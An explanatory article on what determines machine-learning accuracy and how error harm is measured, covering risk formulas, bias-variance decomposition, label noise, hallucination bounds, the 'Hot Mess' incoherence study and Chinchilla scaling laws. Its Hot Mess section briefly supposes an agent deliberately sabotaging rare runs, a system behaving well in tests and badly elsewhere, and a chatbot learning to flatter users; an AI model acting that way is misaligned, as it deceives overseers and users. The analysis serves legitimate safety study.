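# What determines the accuracy of machine-learning systems, and how far the harm from their errors can be limited

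## Accuracy, error and severity

In machine learning, a computer program works out the rules for a task from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Spam filters, medical image readers, driver-assistance systems and chatbots all depend on it. These systems sometimes make errors, such as when a spam filter hides a wanted email or a car's vision software labels a pedestrian as a lamp post. A system's accuracy is the share of a stated set of cases that it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. Severity is how much harm an error does when it happens. A very accurate system whose few errors do great damage can therefore be more harmful than an inaccurate one whose errors do none.

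Engineers therefore want to explain and predict accuracy from the factors that determine it, such as the data, the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. They also want to limit the harm from the errors that remain.

### Training and testing

The easiest case to describe is supervised learning. Developers collect examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "pedestrian" or "vehicle". The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. A large neural network, which is a function built from many layers of simple computing units, can have billions of them. The developers also choose a loss function, which assigns each output a number for how bad it is. When the task is to predict a quantity, the loss is often the square of the gap between prediction and truth. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters, step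 by step, to lower the average loss on the training examples. For a model h and m examples with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, that average is

(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Other kinds of training differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. A language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, so the correct answers are already in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error from rewards or penalties.

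Developers want a low expected loss over all the cases the model will meet in use. They cannot calculate it because they do not know how those cases are distributed, so they estimate it on test examples kept out of training. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on machine learning in cars, medical devices, power grids and similar systems, zero loss on the training data does not guarantee zero loss on new images. Statistical theorems bound the loss, but they rest on assumptions that real deployments violate.

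For a system that writes text or draws pictures, there may be no single right answer. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) therefore defines accuracy as the probability of an "acceptable" response to an input from a given distribution. Somebody then has to decide what is acceptable, and the accuracy figure means little unless the distribution is known.

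A model's loss is also different from the harm it causes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that the usual loss functions measure an abstract distance between the predicted and the true value, without regard to injury or loss of life. It gives an example from a project on loans for solar panels in rural India. Adding applicants' surnames to the model's inputs raised its accuracy by a couple of percentage points, which made it better for the lender. But surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste, so the decisions became less fair and the model became worse for society.

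### From fault to failure

Computer engineers have long distinguished the cause of a mistake from its consequences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out a widely used vocabulary for this. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault often doesn't lead to a failure. It lies dormant until some input activates it, and even then the resulting error may be in a part of the state that the system never uses, new data may overwrite it, or a redundant component may supply the right answer.

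Suppose the people who labelled a car's training images forgot to mark cyclists at dusk. This omission is a fault, and it has no effect on a bright morning. One evening the network computes a wrong internal representation of a cyclist, which is an error, and the detector fails by reporting an empty road. For the car, the detector's failure is a fault in one component. If the radar picks up the cyclist and the car brakes, the car has not failed.

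The meanings of "error", "fault" and "failure" vary between fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which the error comes first and can be a human action, and the fault is its manifestation in the software. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) keeps the older order, in which the fault comes first. It counts flawed data or model design as faults, and semantically wrong text or an unreachable service as failures. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "error" for a wrong output. These usages fit together well enough if "error" means a wrong output of the model, and "failure" (or "misbehaviour") means any departure of the whole deployed system from what it should do.

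Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by severity, from minor failures, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit or beyond comparison with it. Engineers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each grade.

### Probability times severity

The usual way to put frequency and harm into one number is to multiply them and add up over all the ways of failing:

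Risk = Σ P(f) × S(f)

Here P(f) is the probability of failure f and S(f) is its severity. The result is the expected, or average, harm.

A more accurate system can do more harm than a less accurate one if its errors are more severe. For example, a system that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and if each error costs 100 dollars, it loses 1,000 dollars. A system that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors, but if each costs 1 dollar, it loses only 50 dollars. Reducing the first system's loss to 50 dollars would require either raising its accuracy to 99.95% or cutting the cost of each error to 5 dollars.

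Most AI safety benchmarks do not measure the severity of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that multiplying the two to get an expected value can make an extreme but improbable harm count as minimal risk. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars has the same expected cost as the certain loss of one dollar. The problem is worse where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare,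 huge cases dominate the total. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first reading, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be and only then weighs its probability.

The probability of a harm also depends on what one counts as the event. If one conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a certain harm, the risk per conversation looks negligible. But ten million independent conversations in a year would cause about ten such harms on average, and almost certainly at least one. A company that estimates probability from past frequency alone can also report zero for any harm it has not yet observed. Gasiola and colleagues note that this rewards collecting little data.

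### Average cases and worst cases

Training lowers a model's average error, but a low average can hide failures on rare cases. If 10 of 1,000 test images show a pedestrian at night, a detector that misses all ten and gets everything else right is still 99% accurate. Such failures happen in practice, and not only by chance. The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. If the rare cases are also the dangerous ones, this trade-off increases the errors that do the most harm.

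In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake could mean hitting a person. The committee's chair, George Pappas, says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, but safety-critical systems need an error rate of about one in a billion. A system with 97% accuracy has an error rate 30 million times higher than that.

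The comparison is rough because a wrong label is an error in one component, while the one-in-a-billion target applies to a whole system. The National Academies committee made a similar point about the state of the art at the end of 2024. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone could not close the gap, and that engineers would have to build systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not.

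One remedy is to stop asking for a single accuracy figure. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, start from the common practice of splitting one pool of data into a training part and a test part. The two parts then resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the road. They propose writing down the test conditions first, as a requirement, and collecting data to match. Their illustration divides driving into four conditions and gives the share of each:

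| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy | 20% | 10% |

Each condition then has its own required performance, set separately for each kind of mistake. On a fine day, for example, the detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians but only 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians and they take priority. These numbers are made up to show the format and would not be acceptable for a real car.

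Setting a separate requirement for each condition shows developers where a system fails, which a single figure can hide. A detector that is 99% accurate in the three more common conditions and 80% accurate on rainy nights averages 97.1% when the four are weighted by how common they are, but it fails the requirement for rainy nights. This approach becomes harder as the list of conditions grows. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision alone, and combinations of conditions multiply quickly. The assumed share of each condition also has to be right, and the shares can change after the system goes into use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the same point about trains, where a claim to detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks is meaningful only for the expected operating environment.

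### What it means to understand accuracy

An engineer who claims to understand a system's accuracy may mean that they can split its past errors by cause. The National Academies committee recommends separating uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by noisy measurements, bad labels or facts the sensors never recorded. More data reduces only the first kind; more training photographs, for example, would not let a camera see round a corner.

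To predict a model's future accuracy, developers can train it on increasing amounts of data, plot the accuracy each time, and extend the curve to estimate how much data they need for a given target. This can work well even if nobody knows why the curve has its shape, but it requires future cases to resemble past ones.

Another kind of knowledge is causal, such as knowing whether a better camera would help more than cleaner labels, or what would happen if a nearby hospital used the same model. The committee mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A forecast of its accuracy on more photographs of the same kind could have been exactly right but would have been useless for a bear on grass. To find such dependence, testers have to intervene, for example by changing the background while keeping the animal the same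 and checking whether the answer changes. Anyone deciding where to spend money needs causal knowledge, which is generally the hardest kind to get.

### What it means to limit harm

"Limiting failures" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean limiting how often failures happen, how much harm they do on average, or how much harm any one of them can do. The earlier system made 10 errors that cost 100 dollars each. Another system could also make 10 errors, nine costing 1 dollar and one costing 991. The frequency and average cost would be the same, but the worst failure would be almost ten times as bad. A rule that blocks any loss above 100 dollars would prevent the 991-dollar loss but would not affect the first system. Because the rule applies to each failure separately, it would still allow a total loss of 100,000 dollars over 1,000 decisions, unless something also limited the number of failures.

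Making failures rarer can make them more severe. *Safety*, a textbook chapter from a Carnegie Mellon course on machine learning, uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early limits the harm even if the walls are thin. The chapter compares better accuracy to thicker walls because it makes mistakes rarer without changing the harm each one does.

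Varshney and Alemzadeh take four strategies from general engineering and look for their counterparts in machine learning.

*Inherently safe design* removes the hazard, as when builders leave hydrogen out of an airship. The proposed counterpart in machine learning is a model simple enough for people to read, using only inputs causally related to the outcome. In an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, readable rules showed that some predictions relied on contract terms from a company IBM had acquired, a pattern that would not last. Using such a model is a weaker measure than leaving out hydrogen, because it makes some errors less likely but does not limit the harm from the rest.

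*Safety reserves* are spare capacity, such as the extra strength that lets a beam carry several times its intended load. In machine learning, developers can prepare for the worst of several assumptions about future data. For each assumption, they compare a model's expected loss with that of the best possible model, then choose the model whose largest gap or ratio is smallest. This limits the average loss in the worst foreseen setting, but the model can still make a severe individual error or perform badly in a setting that nobody considered.

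*Safe fail* means that a system remains safe when it stops working as intended, like an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. A model can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. It usually does this when a case is close to the boundary between two answers, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little where training examples are scarce, and they would send every such rare case to a person. The IBM data, for example, contained only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion. When decisions take milliseconds, no person can step in, so the system needs a way to stop by itself.

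*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. For machine learning, the paper adds software that guides inexperienced users through setting up a model, and publishing training data so that outsiders can look for hazards. These safeguards depend on people noticing a problem and acting on it. They can make failures rarer, but they don't guarantee an upper limit.

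## Splitting error into noise, bias and variance

More data, a larger network and longer training each reduce a different part of a model's error. Statisticians split the error into parts with different causes to show which of these changes would help.

### Four parts of an error

Imagine three other predictors beside the trained model. The *best possible predictor* gives, for every input, the answer with the lowest expected loss. The *best model of its kind* is what the developers would get from their chosen network design with unlimited data and perfect training. The *best fit* is the version of that network with the lowest average loss on the training examples they actually have. Suppose these three have error rates of 4%, 6% and 9%, and the trained model has 10%. Then

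10% = 4% + (6% − 4%) + (9% − 6%) + (10% − 9%)

The 4% is irreducible error, which remains because the inputs do not settle the answer. The next 2% is approximation error, the price of using this kind of model. Estimation error, the price of having limited data, is 3%, and optimisation error, the price of imperfect training, is 1%. With R for expected loss, the general formula is

R(trained) = R(best possible) + [R(best of its kind) − R(best possible)] + [R(best fit) − R(best of its kind)] + [R(trained) − R(best fit)]

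The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any model and any loss function. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced the approximation and estimation parts in the 1970s. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the optimisation part in 2007 and set out how each part usually moves:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
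|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family of models | falls | rises | depends | rises |
| More training examples | same | falls | depends | rises |
| Less exact training | same | same | rises | falls |

When data is scarce but computing time is plentiful, developers can train until the optimisation error is negligible and balance only the other two errors. When computing time is the limit, exact training can be wasteful. The training loss is only an estimate of the loss on new cases, so there is little point in minimising it more precisely than the estimate is accurate. Bottou and Bousquet showed that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each randomly chosen example, is a poor way to minimise the training loss but gives some of the best results on new cases for a fixed computing time, because it processes more examples in that time.

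### Which parts can be measured

Developers can estimate the total from test examples. The parts are harder, because each involves a predictor that nobody has.

Measuring irreducible error directly requires many cases with identical inputs, to see how often their true answers differ. That is possible for a form with five tick-boxes but not for photographs, which almost never repeat. Estimation error can be observed indirectly, as the part of the error that shrinks when developers add training data. The level at which the curve of error against data seems to flatten is a guess at irreducible and approximation error combined, and it depends on the formula used to extend the curve.

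Optimisation error is partly visible during training. If the loss cannot go below zero and the training loss is 0.02, no other parameters could lower it by more than 0.02. But optimisation error is defined on new cases, where it can be negative, because a model whose training is stopped early sometimes does better than the one that best fits the training data.

Researchers can calculate all four parts for artificial problems, where they wrote the rule that generates the data. For real systems they mostly prove upper limits instead. For simple linear models with d parameters and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet give a limit on estimation error proportional to √(d/n), so four times the data halves the limit, though they note that it is often pessimistic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) splits the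 error differently for a broad class of neural networks, and gives a separate limit for error from the data (including wrong labels), error from optimisation, and error from the learned function swinging up and down between training examples.

### Bias and variance

Another way to split error is to compare versions of a model trained on different data. Suppose a team trains the same kind of model on two samples of house sales and uses both versions to price one house. The best possible estimate is 310,000 dollars. The two versions' estimates are 280,000 and 300,000, which average 290,000. In thousands of dollars, the squared gaps from 310 are 900 and 100, so the average squared error is 500. Of this, 400 is squared bias, because the average estimate is 20 too low, and 100 is variance, because each estimate is 10 from their average.

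The sum works out because each gap is the gap between the best estimate and the average answer, plus the gap between the average answer and this particular one. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero. Adding the scatter of real prices around the best estimate gives the full formula:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Brown and Ali (2024) proved in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that bias is not in general the same as approximation error, nor variance the same as estimation error, though textbooks often treat them that way. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance, and optimisation error belongs to variance. They give the example of a model that can only draw a single step, with one value below a cut-off and another above it. Two such models trained on different data put the step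 in different places, so their average has two steps and can fit the data better than any single-step model could. In their experiment with decision trees, bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep, but even the best tree of that depth still made errors, so zero bias did not mean that the trees were flexible enough.

The bias–variance formula holds for squared error and a family of related losses, but not in this form for a plain count of right and wrong answers. Measuring variance only requires retraining the model and comparing its answers, but measuring bias requires knowing the right answer.

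### Wrong labels in the training data

So far the training answers have been correct, apart from unavoidable noise. In practice people supply many of them, and people make mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with three sources of error:

label = truth + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + situational noise

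Labelling errors can come from the item, the annotator or the situation. In the item "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", even a careful reader may wonder whether the bird or the cage can talk. An annotator without medical training may repeatedly misjudge health claims. The same person may also give different labels when tired or distracted, which is called situational noise. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three sources in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, they also allow the correct label to differ between annotators, in which case some of the disagreement is not error.

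Random and systematic labeling errors affect a model differently. If annotators flip 20% of yes-or-no labels at random, four out of five similar examples still have the right label, so the model will learn the right answer with enough data. Random flips mainly add variance. If every annotator mislabels cyclists at dusk, the model learns the mistake, and more data from the same annotators will reinforce it.

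Wrong labels can also pass for a limit of the model. Programs that work out which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as a river bank or a savings bank, had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), researchers had a leading language model relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three of the old systems and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched. What had looked like approximation error was partly bad labels. (Mistakes in the test labels are a separate problem, which belongs with test design.)

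The evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed. Developers often train language models on mathematics with a program that rewards the model when its final answer matches a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the program rewards a wrong output. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, with a measurable loss at 20–30% and no level that was harmless. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training with up to 30% wrong rewards gave results close to those of clean training in most of seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%.

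A loss of a point or two could count as both "measurable" and "close to clean", so the two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest. In the experiments that found no safe level of noise, training with only wrong answers lowered accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by only 11.4% compared with clean training. That suggests much of the models' skill came from earlier training rather than the rewards. It also means that the noise level one model tolerates is a poor guide to what another will.

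### Double descent

Textbooks used to teach that a model's error on new cases falls and then rises in a U-shaped curve as the model grows. A small model has high bias because it cannot express the real pattern, and a large one has high variance because it fits chance patterns in its training data. Textbooks therefore advised developers to choose the size with the lowest error on new cases.

Modern neural networks go far past that point. Many have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including wrong labels, and still do well on new cases. As the number of parameters increases, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern "double descent" in 2019. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to about three decades before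 it was named and shows that it isn't peculiar to neural networks by demonstrating it in a linear model.

At the peak there is roughly one way to fit the training data, so the model has to twist itself to pass through every noisy point, and a different sample would give a very different result. A larger model has many exact fits available, and common training methods tend to pick a smooth one. Variance therefore shoots up and comes down again. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* gives a formula for an idealised linear model with more parameters than examples. If γ is the number of parameters per training example, S the strength of the true pattern and σ² the noise, then for very large problems, leaving out irreducible error, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) has

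error = S × (1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1)

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. With S = 1, this gives:

| Parameters per example | Bias² | Variance if σ² = 0.25 | Error if σ² = 0.25 | Error if σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 40.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.34 |

Larger models are not always better, even when double descent occurs. With little noise, the error falls steeply after the peak but rises again beyond two parameters per example. With a lot of noise, the error keeps falling, but all of these models still do worse than always predicting zero, which would have an error of 1.

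The formula also ties the peak to label noise, and experiments show the same link. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), researchers trained image classifiers on 50,000 small photographs with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels deliberately wrong. More wrong labels made the peak higher and moved it towards larger models.

These findings contradict the assumption that bias must rise when variance falls, and vice versa, but the bias–variance formula still holds because it is algebra. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports networks in which both fell as the layers got wider. It also points out that the neural-network experiments in the 1992 paper that brought the trade-off into machine learning did not support it either. In *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that bias and variance are roughly equal for each image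 that a group of networks classifies correctly.

The peak matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Developers who stop training early usually don't see it, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Why language models produce false statements

A base model, which is a language model trained only to imitate text, sometimes produces plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some of these follow from the statistics of training, even when every sentence in the training data is true.

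They start with a finite set of plausible outputs, divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces something in E. They then turn the model into a judge of validity. The judge sees a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. It calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the judge is wrong on a share err_iiv of the mixture ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid"), then

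err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it would classify as valid and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof bounds the errors that the judge accepts and those it rejects separately. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces accepted errors at least as often as a uniform draw from E would. For rejected outputs, the model's total probability is within δ of the total that the training distribution gives to rejected valid statements. At most |V|/|E| of the model's total falls on valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two bounds gives the formula, with a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the judge's mixture.

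When the analysis includes questions, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong replies to each question. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the judge gets 20% of statements about birthdays wrong and the model is well calibrated, at least 39% of the model's replies about birthdays are false.

Birthdays are also the standard example of facts with no pattern, since knowing a thousand of them does not help predict the next. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is at least about the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate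 the probability of meeting something new. A model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen, and if it imitates how often people answer such questions, it will usually give a date.

The exact version subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and holds with 99% probability. With a million examples, the sample-size term subtracts almost 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum drops from 20% to below 8%. With a billion, it subtracts only half a point. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as strong as possible for this kind of fact.

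The singleton result assumes that correct answers are random and independent of each other, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Both results assume error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail, but they do not prove this.

Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily change. Standard pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, scaling all the high probabilities up or down together would lower the loss. Later training does not have to keep it small. A system that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that answers from a fixed database and declines everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in general. They argue that hallucinations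 persist largely because tests give no credit for declining to answer.

The theorem lets us apply the four-part split to language models. A model that gets a birthday wrong because the date was not in its training data is making an estimation error. Other falsehoods come from approximation error. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, correctly answered 1.

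### Repeated runs of one finished model

DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong dates when the researchers asked three times for Kalai's birthday. A language model produces probabilities for the next word, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Bias and variance apply here too, but across repeated runs instead of repeated training.

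Take a question with two options, where A is correct and the model picks it in 60% of runs. Write the right answer as (1, 0), a run that picks A as (1, 0) and a run that picks B as (0, 1). A wrong run has a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, so the average is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. The average answer is (0.6, 0.4), which gives

bias² = 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32

variance = 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.48

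Variance therefore makes up 60% of the error. Taking the majority answer from five independent runs reduces it, because the chance that at least three of them pick A is 68%.

If the model picks A only 40% of the time, the same vote is right just 32% of the time. The model's most common answer is now wrong, and the model is sometimes right only because its answers vary between runs. Adding more runs makes the vote increasingly certain to return the most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

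Average accuracy does not show how much voting will help. If a model is right 60% of the time on every two-option question, a majority vote over five runs raises its accuracy to 68%. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest gains nothing. A third model, right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, also averages 60%, but voting raises it to only 63%. To predict the benefit, developers have to run the model several times on each question.

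### The Hot Mess study

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that humans are intelligent and yet "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour, and suggested that AI might fail in the same way. He was questioning a common assumption about dangerous AI, that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently, even if it was the wrong one.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* by measuring what share of a model's error is variance between runs. This share, which they call "error-incoherence", is 0 if the model fails the same way every time and 1 if its errors average out completely. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, on science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairing real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model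 would accept being switched off. They normally took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs per set. The main results use a measure of error based on probabilities, but squared error gave the same pattern.

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in runs longer than the median for that question than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

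Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions but a larger share on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The team also trained small models of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In these models, greater size reduced bias much faster than variance. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues described the link between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent" and the effect of length as the most robust finding.

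Setting the models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging repeated answers reduced variance more. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. In the two-option case above, averaging five runs would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.096 and leave the bias at 0.32. Averaging is often useless for an agent that acts in the world, because its first attempt may do something irreversible, such as deleting files.

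### Are inconsistent errors less dangerous?

Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputes this on the forum LessWrong in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the paper's emphasis is selective because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size. RobertM also argues that the small models that imitated an algorithm were biased because they lacked skill, which is poor evidence about a capable system pursuing a different goal. A member of the research team replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured.

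The result on length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. A long argument may be able to make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one. If so, errors would scatter more in long runs because of the questions, whatever the model. Comparing runs of the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

A high share of variance also doesn't show how much error there is or how severe it is. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise works perfectly. If a deletion scores 1 and a normal run scores 0, the average squared error is 0.001, the squared bias is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000999. This measure therefore classes the failure as 99.9% "incoherent", and it would class any sufficiently rare failure in a similar way. Yet 10,000 runs would still destroy about ten databases.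 An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in 1,000, chosen at random, would get the same score.

The reassuring view still has some merit, because errors that differ from run to run are easier to catch by comparing runs, and they do not add up to a plan that many copies of a system carry out together. This helps when someone compares the runs before anything irreversible happens, and when the samples include the situations that matter. A system that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would show neither bias nor variance in the tests. RobertM makes the related objection that the paper largely assumes such deceptive systems away.

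Bias can be measured only against a target. In the two-option case, the same model answers have a variance of 0.48 whichever option counts as correct, but that variance is 60% of the error if A is correct and 40% if B is. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with an agreed answer, and for open-ended safety questions they reported only how much the answers varied. They also distinguish between how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. A chatbot trained on user ratings may learn to flatter everyone, which is no bias relative to the ratings but a large bias relative to honest advice.

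## Predicting accuracy from model size, compute and data

Splitting error into parts shows why a larger model or more data lowers the loss, but not by how much. Developers of large language models need to estimate this in advance, because a full-size training run is usually too expensive to repeat. They train many small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the size they plan to build.

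### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used scaling law comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

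Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers are fitted constants. L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain and right every time. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

E is the irreducible error, which here comes from the unpredictability of text. A/N^a is the approximation error of a model with N parameters. B/D^b covers both estimation and optimisation error, because more text also means more training.

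With the constants published in 2022, the law is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520. The loss is therefore

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Hoffmann and colleagues built this model, called Chinchilla, to test their analysis. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Both models took about the same compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × N × D). For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the total by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla did score higher on a wide range of tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its 67.5% was more than seven points above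 Gopher's score.

Because the exponents are small, each further improvement takes a larger increase in parameters or data. Halving the size term takes almost eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Adding parameters or text does not lower E.

### Later estimates of the constants

The 2022 constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of about 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their own fit to this data was

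L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give these losses (the terms are rounded):

| Constants | Irreducible | Size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The totals are close, but the 2024 constants move about half of the data term into the irreducible error. Unlimited text could lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.16 under the 2022 constants, but by only 0.08 under the 2024 constants. A formula can therefore predict the total loss well and still be wrong about how much of it more data would remove.

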